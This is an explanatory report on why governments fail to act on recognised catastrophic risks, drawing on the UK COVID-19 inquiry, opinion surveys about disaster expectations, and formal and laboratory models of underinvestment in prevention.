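# Why governments fall short of expected action on recognised catastrophic threats

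## What counts as a recognised threat, an expected response and a failure to act

Many governments keep a list of disasters that could strike their countries, and people commonly assume that a listed danger will meet a fast and forceful response. Political scientists, economists, auditors and public inquiries have examined how well that assumption holds. Much of the recent evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the statutory inquiry into the United Kingdom's handling of the pandemic, puts the toll at about 22 million excess deaths worldwide (deaths above the number expected in normal times).

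From 2005, the UK government's risk assessments ranked an influenza pandemic above every other civil emergency. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) warned that half the population might fall ill and that between 20,000 and 750,000 people might die. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing papers described pandemic flu as the government's highest risk and put its likelihood at 3% in any given year. In February and March 2020, with a new coronavirus already spreading, a group of officials reviewed the government's pandemic plans and judged that 82% of them could not meet the demands of a real incident, according to *The government’s preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The report added that many other governments were underprepared too. Yet according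 to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, the deputy chief medical officer for England had praised the UK at an early press conference as an "international exemplar" of preparedness.

Whether this record amounts to a failure depends on what exactly officials had recognised, and on whose expectation they disappointed.

### Recognition by experts, officials and the public

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or gravely harm people worldwide, such as a severe pandemic, nuclear war or extreme climate change. Definitions differ in how severe the harm must be. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) refers to the potential to "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". A US statute of December 2022, now in the US Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, is stricter. It covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization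 at the global scale", and uses a separate term, existential risk, for outcomes that would end in human extinction. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths. COVID-19 easily meets the first definition. Whether it set back civilization is arguable, and the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK inquiry that on the scale of potential pandemics it was "possibly quite far from the top".

In this report, a recognised threat is a danger that a government's own documents, advisers or risk registers had named before it struck. A warning in a novel or a newspaper column does not count. The American statute names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies, and directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Being named is enough for recognition,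 so all of these have been recognised threats in the United States since 2022 at the latest, regardless of what anyone has done about them since.

Experts, officials and the public can recognise the same danger at different times, or in different forms. Coronaviruses had already caused several "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters or near misses that show a larger one is possible. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) appeared in 2012. Hallett records that British scientists had come to see coronaviruses as a "clear and present danger". Officials had also listed a new infectious disease as a risk, but they had modelled it on SARS and assumed that it would stay small. Their classified 2019 assessment allowed for 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and 200 from any other emerging disease.

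Whether the government recognised the threat that struck in 2020 depends on how broadly that threat is described, and a broader description makes it easier to say afterwards that the government knew. It had recognised the threat of a pandemic and the threat of new coronaviruses, but its planning scenarios did not include a coronavirus pandemic.

The public knew less. The government kept such information confidential until it published the first national register in 2008, the trade magazine Strategic Risk reported at the time. Twelve years later, the BBC's *Coronavirus is here. What else should we be worried about?* still called the register "little-known". Even professional emergency planners may not share the official ranking. A pandemic had the highest impact rating on the 2025 register, but business continuity practitioners placed it only 15th when they ranked incidents by likelihood,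 according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025*. The two rankings do not contradict each other, since one measures harm and the other near-term likelihood, but they suggest how a danger at the top of a government's list can be a low priority for working managers.

### What people want and what they predict

"Expect" has two meanings, and people often conflate them when arguing about disappointing governments. A normative expectation is what people think a government ought to do, and a predictive expectation is what they think it will do. Hjortskov (2020), in *Personality traits in citizen expectations towards public services*, describes predictive expectations as neutral forecasts and normative expectations as based on a person's own values.

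The response gap is the difference between what a government did and what people expected of it, so the term only makes sense if we say whether the expectation is normative (what the government should do) or predictive (what it will do). Suppose a nurse believes that her government should restrict travel within one week of the first credible warning of a new virus, but predicts that it will take eight weeks because she has seen ministers dither before. If the government takes six weeks, it is five weeks late by her normative expectation and two weeks early by her predictive one.

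Something like this happened on a large scale in 2020. Hallett calls the UK's legally enforced stay-at-home order of 23 March "hitherto unimaginable". A citizen could think the order came too late and still be astonished that the government issued it.

Everyday reasoning slides from one meaning to the other. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers on risk, put a common line of thought into words: national governments must protect their citizens from the gravest dangers, so surely they have well-funded and well-practised plans. The "must" is normative and the "surely" is predictive, and nothing carries the reasoner from one to the other except trust. (Their own view is that governments often have no such plans, with national defence a partial exception.)

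Survey researchers have run into the same problem. According to the abstract of *Everything Is Relative*, citizens' expectations seemed to have almost no effect on their satisfaction with services in a series of studies because of inattention to the distinction and weak measurement. The experiment in *Interpreting expectations* found that citizens varied widely in how they understood questions about what they expected. Some exploratory evidence also suggests that the two attitudes have different roots. Hjortskov found that agreeable, conscientious and open people tend to hold higher normative expectations, but none of the personality traits he measured was associated with predictive ones. A poll that asks only what people "expect" of their government is therefore hard to interpret.

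### Four stages of government action

In its *National Risk Register* (2020), the UK government lists its duties as identifying, assessing, preparing for and responding to risks, and then helping communities to recover. That list ends with recovery, but judging a government over several disasters also requires knowing what it did with the lessons. It therefore helps to divide the work into four stages: assessing the danger, preventing it or preparing for it, responding once it strikes, and following through afterwards.

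Prevention means spending or rules that a government puts in place before a disaster. It includes mitigation, which makes the event rarer or less harmful, and preparedness, which builds the capacity to cope. Relief is spending after a disaster on compensation, recovery and rebuilding. Follow-through is whether a government funds, enacts and keeps the reforms it promises after a disaster.

A government that succeeds at one stage may still fail at the next. In 2018–19, Northern Ireland's health department accurately recorded in its risk register that poor planning might leave health and social care unable to cope with an emergency. It then did too little about this risk because, the inquiry heard, it lacked resources. A government can also misjudge a threat and still be partly prepared for it. The UK's assessors had underrated new diseases, but the protective equipment that officials had stockpiled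 for other outbreaks was still useful against COVID-19.

New Zealand prepared badly for a pandemic but acted when one came. Matt Boyd, writing on a University of Otago blog, recalls that he and a colleague offered to study when closing the border in a pandemic would make economic sense, and that the Ministry of Health told them border closure would never be a policy option. The country closed its border in 2020, which Boyd counts among its most effective measures. Boyd has a stake in this account because the rejected proposal was his own, but the reversal is a matter of record. In the UK, by contrast, the Covid inquiry judged the response itself "too little, too late" in its second report, as Dunton (2025) reported in *Covid Inquiry*.

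The clearest British example of follow-through is the response to foot-and-mouth disease, which cost the country about £8 billion in 2001 but £15 million in a 2007 outbreak. The Cabinet Office credits "greatly improved response arrangements". The government is judging its own work here, and luck may explain some of the difference, but the difference is large. The record on pandemics is more mixed. After a 2016 exercise called Cygnus, officials drafted a bill that later became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. A lesson from Winter Willow, a 2007 exercise, was that organisations needed to coordinate their continuity plans with their partners' plans, but by early 2020 only 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully addressed what to do if a supplier or delivery partner dropped out.

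### What a claim of failure needs

To say that a government failed to act, a critic needs a benchmark, a date by which the government knew of the danger, and an action it could have taken at the time.

The benchmark for an expected response might be what the public thinks the government should do, the government's own stated standard or what comparable countries do. Perfection is too high a standard. Two expert witnesses on infectious disease told the UK inquiry that it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. Hallett agreed, but still found serious errors. A government's own standard would often be the fairest test, but it may not have one. The National Audit Office saw no evidence that ministers had agreed, before COVID-19, how much pandemic risk they were willing to accept. Without such a decision, it is hard to tell whether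 a gap in preparation was a deliberate choice to save money or an oversight.

It is hard to fix the date when a government recognised a threat, because knowledge comes by degrees. The UK had recognised the threat of pandemic influenza by 2005 at the latest. For other dangerous new respiratory diseases, the date could be the SARS outbreak or February 2013, when an expert committee advised the Department of Health that such an event was likely but that nobody could yet estimate its scale. The choice of date determines how many years the government had to act. The same problem arises once an outbreak has begun, when the possible dates are days or weeks apart.

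The action available to officials is limited by their powers, money and staff. Katharine Hammond, who ran the UK's civil contingencies secretariat until August 2020, told the inquiry that it "did not realistically have the capacity" to plan for several pandemic scenarios. The auditors' figures partly support her, since the secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time posts to a possible departure from the European Union without a deal. This excuses the secretariat more than the ministers above it, who could choose how to allocate staff. Other countries' responses are also evidence of what action was available. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* summarised the inquiry's account that Asian countries with experience of SARS or MERS suppressed their first waves with testing, tracing, quarantine and border controls, so these measures were possible for at least some governments.

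All three judgements are exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Several witnesses and government departments told the inquiry that COVID-19 had been a "black swan", a catastrophe beyond reasonable foresight. Boyd prefers "black elephant", a disaster that experts widely predicted but that people call a black swan when it comes. He points to Event 201, an exercise in New York in October 2019 that simulated a coronavirus pandemic with 65 million deaths. Hallett also rejects the black swan description. Boyd and Hallett have the better case that this type of event was foreseeable, because the warnings they cite predate the pandemic. But those warnings don't show that this risk stood out from others at the time. The UK's classified assessment covers around 120 risks, and a reader in 2020 could pick out the relevant one because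 they already knew what had happened.

Outcomes are also weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If the annual likelihood of an influenza pandemic is 3%, as in Hancock's briefing, and the years are independent, the chance of fifteen years without one is 0.97 to the fifteenth power, or about 63%. A government that had not prepared would therefore have a nearly two-in-three chance of no pandemic exposing its failure in that time, and one that had prepared well would have the same chance of seeing no benefit from its spending.

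Successful prevention is even harder to see. SARS ended after about 8,100 known cases, but the count alone does not show how much of that was due to public health workers and how much to the virus itself, which, unlike the one that causes COVID-19, did not spread widely through people without symptoms. Taxpayers may be unable to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm, and false alarms do harm by making people cynical about the next warning. Because inquiries follow disasters, anyone who learns about governments mainly from inquiry reports will read about few of the threats that governments contained.

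### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single method covers all of this. Opinion surveys can record expectations directly if they separate what people think a government ought to do from what they think it will do. Repeated surveys can also detect a rally effect, the short-lived rise in support for a government at the start of a crisis. Formal models can show that certain incentives would be enough to produce inaction, but not that those incentives were at work in a particular cabinet. Laboratory games test whether people behave as the models predict, though usually for small stakes. Election data help show whether voters reward prevention or only relief. Official inquiries can trace who knew what and when, but hindsight can distort their findings as well as inform them. Cross-country statistics can compare excess deaths with a preparedness index, which ranks countries before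 an emergency by their capacity to handle one, but a correlation between the two doesn't establish the cause. Audits of reforms measure whether they were carried out. Case comparisons can include the successes that inquiries miss, but the cases are few and their similarity is debatable. Arguments from the pandemic to larger threats are weaker still because they rest on analogy. When a threat is still unfolding, as artificial intelligence is in 2025 and 2026, observers can record their expectations before they know the outcome, which avoids hindsight but postpones any verdict.

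## Opinion surveys: what people expect of government in an emergency, and how that changes

### Where expectations come from

Few people have first-hand evidence of how their government behaves in a disaster. *The American Preparedness Project* (Petkova, Schlegelmilch and colleagues, 2016) reported on a telephone survey of 1,048 American households by Columbia University's National Center for Disaster Preparedness, in which 84% of respondents had not experienced a major disaster in the previous five years. Such people have to base their expectations on other people's disasters, officials' promises, the news and their general trust in government.

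Half of the Columbia sample said that events such as Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005, or Superstorm Sandy in 2012 had changed how they saw their own household's readiness. But people can take disasters seriously without imagining themselves in one. NYU Wagner, New York University's school of public service, published a survey from before Katrina in which the vast majority of Americans expected a major event somewhere in the country within five years, but many thought it would not strike their own community. Respondents were also confused about where they would turn for help.

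Governments also raise expectations through the aid they give. Patrick Roberts, who studies disaster agencies, observes that American emergency managers now provide more assistance for a greater range of disasters than ever before, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is still a small coordinating body that cannot govern by command. Someone who has seen federal aid reach more and more places may reasonably expect to receive it too, without knowing how little of the response FEMA controls. Roberts also considers FEMA's success in the 1990s an exception. If he is right, people who formed their expectations in that decade were generalising from an unusually good period.

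The effect of news coverage depends partly on trust. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,593 Americans in October 2024, 54% said that the news media had exaggerated the risks of COVID-19 (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025, *5 Years Later*). Eight in ten Republicans thought so, compared with three in ten Democrats. People who believe that journalists exaggerated the last threat have less reason to want a drastic response to the next one. The influence may also run the other way, since people who resented the restrictions had a motive to decide afterwards that the danger had been overstated.

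Expectations can also change within hours of a disaster. In *Dealing with Disaster*, Schneider (2011) uses this to explain why some government responses succeed while others break down in relatively minor crises. Agencies follow bureaucratic norms, with a formal structure, established policies and clear procedures. People caught in a disaster have lost their normal routines. They mill around and compare what they have seen, and rumours spread. Someone proposes an interpretation or a course of action, which sociologists call keynoting. If enough others take it up, it becomes an emergent norm, a rule the group has improvised for the situation. Neighbours might come to agree, for instance, that it is right to take water from a locked shop, or that the National Guard should have arrived by now. On Schneider's account, a response works when official procedures roughly match these new norms. When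 the gap is wide, residents may see an agency as obstructive even if its staff are following their plan exactly.

A Lamar University analysis of focus groups on local government similarly concluded that responses can improve as official plans come closer to how communities behave. But the theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe an emergent norm before the disaster that produces it, and an analyst who infers a wide gap from a failed response is reasoning circularly. Simpler explanations may sometimes be enough. According to the Simons Center's summary of a 2005 article on Katrina, Schneider herself cited setbacks in mobilising resources, personnel problems and a lack of focus. If the theory is right, though, people may judge the government by expectations they form during the crisis, which a poll taken in calm times cannot record.

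### How soon people think help will arrive

The Columbia centre has surveyed Americans about disasters since 2002, and one of its questions measures unusually clearly what people think will happen, as distinct from what they think should happen. Interviewers ask how long first responders, such as firefighters, police, paramedics or the National Guard, would take to arrive and help after a major disaster in the respondent's community. In the 2015 round, 50.8% answered under an hour, 24.1% within several hours, 11.2% within a day and 8.4% within several days, while eleven people, about 1%, said never.

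In 2006, 32% had expected help within an hour. Some of the rise may be an artefact of a change in pollster and the timing of the interviews. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Have False Sense of Security About Catastrophes* (2011), nearly a third of 1,000 adults gave that answer in August 2011, so most of the increase came between a Marist Institute round and an Edison Research round. The 2015 interviews also began less than three weeks after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and another attack occurred in San Bernardino, California, during the fieldwork. The question gives a terrorist attack as an example of a major disaster, and police may well reach an attack on a single building within minutes.

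Emergency agencies promise much less than the public expects. The US government's *Build A Kit* page tells people that they may need to survive on their own for several days. For much of the 2000s, the standard advice was to plan for three days of self-sufficiency. *Citizen Preparedness for Disasters* (2012) gives two reasons: local responders cannot attend to every victim, and outside help may take days to arrive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that state and local governments generally respond first and the federal government assists when an incident exceeds their ability. Irwin Redlener, then the Columbia centre's director, called the public's confidence unrealistic. He noted that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Japanese earthquake of 2011, phones stopped working and police and fire departments could not cope.

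Three-quarters of Americans expected help within hours, and only 8% chose the answer closest to the official advice. The comparison is a little unfair to the public, because "may need to survive" is a warning about a bad case, not a forecast of the typical one. The 2012 article points out that telling people not to expect quick help may also deflect criticism of government inaction. The answers also show some realism, since 38% of people in rural areas, where responders have further to travel, expected help within an hour, compared with 54% in big cities.

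Many of the same people thought poorly of the arrangements behind the response. Only 35% thought their community had an adequate plan for a disaster without warning, and 39% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to respond to a natural disaster. These views are compatible if people trust the local fire crew but not the officials who planned the response. They also show that answers about "the government" depend heavily on which part of it the respondent has in mind.

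People may also use these predictions to decide how much to do for themselves. In FEMA's *Personal Preparedness Survey* (2009), 29% of Americans said they had not prepared because emergency responders would help them, and over 60% expected to rely on responders in the first 72 hours. The same belief was the most common reason for not preparing in Chapman University's *Americans Need a Disaster Reality Check* (2015). In that survey, 86% of respondents thought an emergency kit would improve their chances, but 72% had not tried to assemble one. A stated reason may be only an excuse, so neither survey proves that people would prepare more if they expected less help from responders.

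### The rally of spring 2020 and its decay

In a pandemic, there is no single moment when help should arrive. In early 2020, researchers in Europe instead measured whether governments gained support as they imposed restrictions.

*The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) used a survey that was running across Western Europe in March and April 2020, as governments were ordering people to stay at home. It compared people who answered shortly before their country's lockdown began with people who answered shortly after. Intentions to vote for the party of the prime minister or president were about 4% higher among the later group, and trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were also slightly higher. Left–right attitudes did not change, which suggests that people were rallying to whoever was in charge rather than to a set of policies.

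Schraff (2021), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, doubts that lockdowns caused the rise in political trust. In Dutch survey data from March 2020, trust was already rising with the number of infections before the lockdown began, and people's usual reasons for trusting the government mattered less. He concludes that anxiety led people to rally around existing institutions.

The disagreement matters for studying expectations because a rally caused by fear is weak evidence of what anyone thought of the response. If support rose because of the lockdowns, citizens were rewarding governments for doing what they wanted, or perhaps more than they had predicted. Comparing survey answers from before and after a lockdown can't fully separate the two explanations, because infections and restrictions were increasing in the same weeks.

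In the first weeks of the pandemic, most Americans thought public health officials were doing an excellent or good job, Alec Tyson of Pew recalled in WBHM's *In their own words*. Most Democrats and most Republicans also agreed with the first restrictions on gatherings and businesses. The share of Republicans who rated health officials positively then fell by 58 points between spring 2020 and the start of 2022. Fading fear alone probably does not explain this fall, because it should have lowered approval similarly among Democrats, 79% of whom still approved of the officials' response in October 2024, compared with 35% of Republicans.

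Confidence in scientists fell less steeply. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's best interests fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Tyson and colleagues attribute the decline to Republicans, whose confidence dropped from 85% to 61%. The American rally therefore gave way to a lasting political division, and national averages after 2020 do not show most of it.

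### Verdicts on COVID-19 and predictions for the next pandemic

In late 2024, Americans gave the institutions nearest to them the best ratings for their response to the pandemic. Some 78% said that local hospitals and medical centres had responded well, compared with 56% for public health officials, 49% for state elected officials, 40% for Joe Biden and 38% for Donald Trump.

Opinion on the restrictions themselves was divided. While 44% said that the limits on public activity in their area had been about right, 38% would have preferred fewer and 18% more. A majority therefore thought that officials had set the wrong level of restrictions, but disagreed about whether it was too strict or too lenient. Among Republicans, 62% would have preferred fewer restrictions, while about a quarter of Democrats would have preferred more. No policy could have closed the response gap for both groups, if the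 gap is measured against what people think government ought to do, so a critic who claims that the government fell short of what the public wanted needs to specify which part of the public.

When Pew asked about a future health emergency, 40% of respondents predicted that the country would do better than it had with COVID-19, 43% about the same and 16% worse. About six in ten thought that the public health system would do at least a somewhat good job, including 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. "Better" is a low bar for people who thought the last response was poor. Respondents may also have meant different things by it, since some would consider fewer school closures an improvement while others would want earlier closures.

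Other polls have found similar optimism. In the pandemic's first winter, CKOM reported on a Pew survey of 4,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, who strongly expected governments to handle the next major health emergency better than the current one. In Europe, people who thought their country had done a good job were the most optimistic, so they may have been expecting that success to continue rather than expecting governments to learn from failure. Two years later, Morning Consult (2023) asked US adults whether they trusted public health institutions to manage a future pandemic, given how those institutions had handled COVID-19, and found that 55% did and 37% did not.

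A YouGov poll from the same month suggests that many Americans do expect the government to learn from a disaster. PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network's *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) reports that 45% of 2,000 respondents thought the government had been "very unprepared" for COVID-19, and 24% "somewhat unprepared". Yet 49% believed the country was more prepared for the next pandemic than it had been before COVID-19, and 34% thought it was about as prepared. Both organisations, which commissioned the poll, campaign for spending on pandemic preparedness, and they noted that Congress had failed to act on recent proposals to increase it.

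The pattern was similar after Katrina. Ten years after the hurricane, 68% of the Columbia sample thought the country was better prepared for a major natural disaster than before, although only about a third thought their own community had an adequate plan. Many people seem to assume that a government that has failed badly will fix the problem, even when they know little about whether it did.

### Demands and the people who commission the polls

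Polls on preparedness still rarely ask what a government will do. Most ask what it should do or fund, and majorities usually want more action or funding. In the YouGov poll, 66% supported federal investment in pandemic preparedness, and 63% supported state and local investment. These answers are evidence of what people think governments should do, but they don't show whether people expected the investment to happen.

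Polls that advocates commission also need careful reading, even when a professional firm conducts them. The first question in the YouGov poll asked people whether they agreed that "we are now in an era of increasing risk" from diseases that could arrive "at our doorstep in a matter of days". They then answered questions about their own losses in the pandemic before any about government spending. That order may have made them more willing to support the spending.

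The poll's estimate of what Americans would personally pay depends heavily on whether it uses the mean or the median. Respondents named a yearly contribution towards a reliable system for preventing pandemics. After the analysts removed implausible answers, the mean was $580 and the median was $25. The mean was much higher because a few people named very large sums, up to $240,000, while 654 people offered nothing. If 144 million taxpayers each gave the median amount, the total would be $3.6 billion a year. If they each gave the mean, it would be $83.5 billion, which is the only total in the executive summary.

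Some newer figures come from the same kind of sponsor, ONE, which campaigns for global health funding. Its *Survey Finds Rising Support for Global Disease Funding in 2026* (2026) describes a poll of 8,040 American adults in which 72% supported US funding for disease prevention abroad and 9% opposed it. Support had been 65% in June 2025, and ONE acknowledges that the poll does not identify why it rose. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, so the results don't show whether voters would reward a government that spent money on prevention instead of something else.

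People may also describe themselves too favourably. In the Columbia telephone survey, about half of households claimed to have a disaster plan and supplies, but a follow-up question showed that only 35% had adequate ones. When the centre asked the same questions online, the figures were 40% and 20%. The researchers could not say which set was closer to the truth. If a change of method can shift answers to a factual question about people's own households by ten points or more, a difference of a few points between two polls about governments is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

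### How a majority can underestimate itself

In the largest survey of this kind on climate change, *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) questioned almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 89% said their national government should do more to fight global warming, and 69% said they would be willing to contribute 1% of their income every month. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would be willing to contribute that much, 26 percentage points below the actual share. The average guess was too low in every country.

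Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately hold a view but believe that most others do not. This can keep a majority quiet. In a town of 100 adults, for example, 69 might be willing to publicly support a tax for a flood wall, but only if they thought at least half the town agreed. If each of them guesses that only 43 do, none of them will speak up at the council meeting, and councillors will hear only from opponents. The councillors will conclude that there is little demand for the wall, and the supporters, having heard nobody agree with them, will become surer that they are in a minority. Publishing the true number would give all 69 a reason to speak, without changing anyone's mind about floods.

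Real people are less uniform than this, and some will speak regardless of what their neighbours think. But Andre and colleagues found that people were more willing to contribute where they believed more of their compatriots would, as one would expect if many people cooperate only when others do. The correlation could also arise because people guess others' views from their own.

The size of the misperception is also uncertain. Agreeing to a hypothetical contribution is easier than paying one, and many respondents in the YouGov poll answered zero, which suggests that people become less generous when they have to name a figure. Some respondents who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many people would really pay, and their guess could be closer to that number than the 69% who said they would.

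Misperception among citizens also cannot explain government inaction by itself. Ministers have access to opinion polls and are unlikely to miss a demand that 89% of people share. They may still doubt that people would accept the costs, or they may misjudge voters as much as voters misjudge one another. The survey covers neither possibility. It also included no question about what people thought their governments would actually do about the climate, so it cannot show whether the 89% were disappointed by inaction or had predicted it.

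## Formal models and laboratory games: why a known danger can go unaddressed

Formal models show that a country can end up unprotected against a danger even when everyone involved understands it and reasons well about it. So if 89% of people want their government to do more, and ministers can read the polls, inaction doesn't prove that anyone is being foolish or negligent. A formal model specifies who the actors are, what they want, what each of them knows and in what order they move. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no actor could do better by changing only their own actions.

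### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Preventing a disaster usually means paying now for benefits that arrive over many years. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a model to explain why elected governments find this so hard. In the model, politicians know their own motives, but voters can only guess at them. An incumbent chooses how much to spend on prevention, and voters then decide whether to re-elect the incumbent. In equilibrium, incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters. Voters are certain of this, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

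The voters in this model are fully rational, neither short-sighted nor confused. An example with invented numbers shows how they could still behave so oddly. Suppose that 70% of incumbents are honest and propose a prevention programme only when the danger justifies it, which is half the time. The other 30% always propose one, because they can divert some of the money to themselves or their friends. Voters can see the proposal but cannot judge whether the danger justifies it.

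Out of 100 incumbents, 35 honest ones and all 30 dishonest ones will propose a programme. When a voter sees a proposal, the chance that the incumbent is honest drops from 70% to 35 in 65, or about 54%. A challenger from the same pool of politicians is still 70% likely to be honest, so the voter prefers the challenger. The 35 incumbents who propose nothing are all honest, so the voter keeps them.

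The result depends little on the exact numbers. If honest incumbents proposed prevention 90% of the time, a proposal would still slightly lower the chance that the incumbent is honest, to 68%. A proposal stops being a bad sign only if honest politicians propose prevention as often as dishonest ones do.

Honest incumbents can make the same calculation, so those who want to stay in office will hold back even when the danger is real. Once they all do so, anyone who still proposes a programme is certain to be dishonest, which makes the voters' suspicion self-fulfilling. Voters know that they lose a worthwhile programme in 35 of every 100 terms of office. Promising to reward prevention would not help, because by election day the incumbent has already spent or stolen the money, and voters are only deciding who should govern next. If dishonest incumbents also value office more than the money, they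 will hold back too, so nobody proposes a programme and voters have no reason to remove anyone. That version comes closest to Gailmard and Patty's result, in which re-election rates are high and voters rarely need to carry out their punishment.

Gailmard and Patty argue that their equilibrium fits the main patterns in research on disasters and voting. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), for instance, found that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness. The example suggests one reason for the difference. After a hurricane, everyone can see the damage, so honest and dishonest politicians alike will propose relief, and voters can't infer a politician's motives from the proposal.

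Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023) tested a similar idea in *Who Do You Trust?*, using an economic game that simulated a disaster. They examined whether citizens hesitate to pay for prevention because the problem is too complex or because they expect leaders to behave badly. They concluded that institutions that constrain leaders help people prevent disaster. Talbot Andrews told UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, that committing prevention funds to specific uses in advance might increase trust. Andrews gave the example of a mayor in a small Oklahoma town who asked for prevention money with few details and was able to "essentially embezzle four million dollars". In the worked example, if nobody could divert the funds, the dishonest politician would no longer have a reason to always propose a programme, so voters would no longer have that reason to be suspicious.

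But voters can only punish spending they notice. Few people in Britain had heard of the national risk register, and a minister who rewrote the pandemic plans in 2018 would have had little to fear from voters who did not know the plans existed. *The Curse of Intangibility* offers an explanation that fits such cases better and does not assume that politicians are corrupt. It classifies policies by whether people can observe the results and whether they can attribute them to anyone. The results of prevention are hard to observe and hard to attribute, so the paper predicts that governments will underinvest in prevention however cost-effective it is. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper calls for experiments to test it.

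### Protection that several states share

A government may also hold back because other countries would receive most of the benefit. Suppose ten states face a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 20 units, so each has an expected loss of 2 units. Each state can pay 1 unit towards prevention. Whether they pay depends on how the payments reduce the risk.

Suppose each payment cuts the risk by one percentage point. A state that pays reduces its own expected loss by 1% of 20, or 0.2, at a cost of 1. Paying leaves it 0.8 worse off whatever the others do, so nobody pays and each state keeps its expected loss of 2. If all ten paid, the risk would fall to zero and each would lose only the 1 it paid. Economists call this a linear public good, because every contribution adds the same amount to a benefit that all share. It is a form of the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does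 better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

Now suppose that prevention is a threshold public good, which works only if all ten states pay, as with a sea wall that is useless if it has a gap. If the other nine have paid, the tenth will spend 1 to remove an expected loss of 2. If nobody else has paid, a single payment is wasted. Everyone paying and nobody paying are therefore both stable, and the states need confidence in one another. Paying makes sense for a state if it sees at least an even chance that all nine others will pay. If it thinks they will decide independently, it has to be about 93% sure of each one, because 0.93 to the ninth power is just over a half.

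Diplomats can help to create that confidence, because a state that expects the others to keep an agreement has no reason to break it. The economist Scott Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such conditions "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

But this depends on knowing where the threshold is. Suppose the scientists can say only that it lies somewhere between one and ten payments, with each number equally likely. Any one payment now has a one-in-ten chance of being decisive, so it is worth a tenth of 2, or 0.2, to the state that makes it, the same as in the linear case. Again nobody pays, even though the danger is as large as before and the states understand it as well as anyone can.

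Free riding of this kind cannot explain every failure to prepare. Continuity plans and protective equipment in British hospitals mainly protect people in Britain, so the UK government had little to gain from leaving them to other countries. The theory applies better to measures whose benefits cross borders, such as cutting emissions or detecting new viruses early.

### Laboratory groups with a target to reach

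Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) turned the threshold problem into a game for real money in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120 by the end. If it did, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game. The experimenters promised to spend a successful group's fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

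If every player paid €2 a round, each was certain to finish with €20. If nobody contributed, each player either kept €40 or lost it all, for an average of €36 when the risk of loss was 10%, €20 when it was 50% and €4 when it was 90%. Reaching the target was therefore worth less on average than contributing nothing at 10% risk, the same at 50% and five times as much at 90%. Yet even at 90%, only about half of the groups avoided the loss, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated that version of the game ten years later.

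Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players negotiate and varied what the players knew about the threshold. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and ran four versions of a game, each with ten groups of ten. Each player had €11 to pay for up to 20 poker chips to contribute. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned €0.05 for each member of the group. Each player also had a separate €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would lose money overall.

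In the simplest version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Players each went home with €32.50 if everyone gave 15 chips, and €16 if nobody gave any. In another version, players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. In the other two, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after the players had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. The groups' averages, with individual pledges multiplied by ten, were as follows.

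| What was uncertain | Proposed target | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold and size of the loss | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, a single player gave far less than pledged. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

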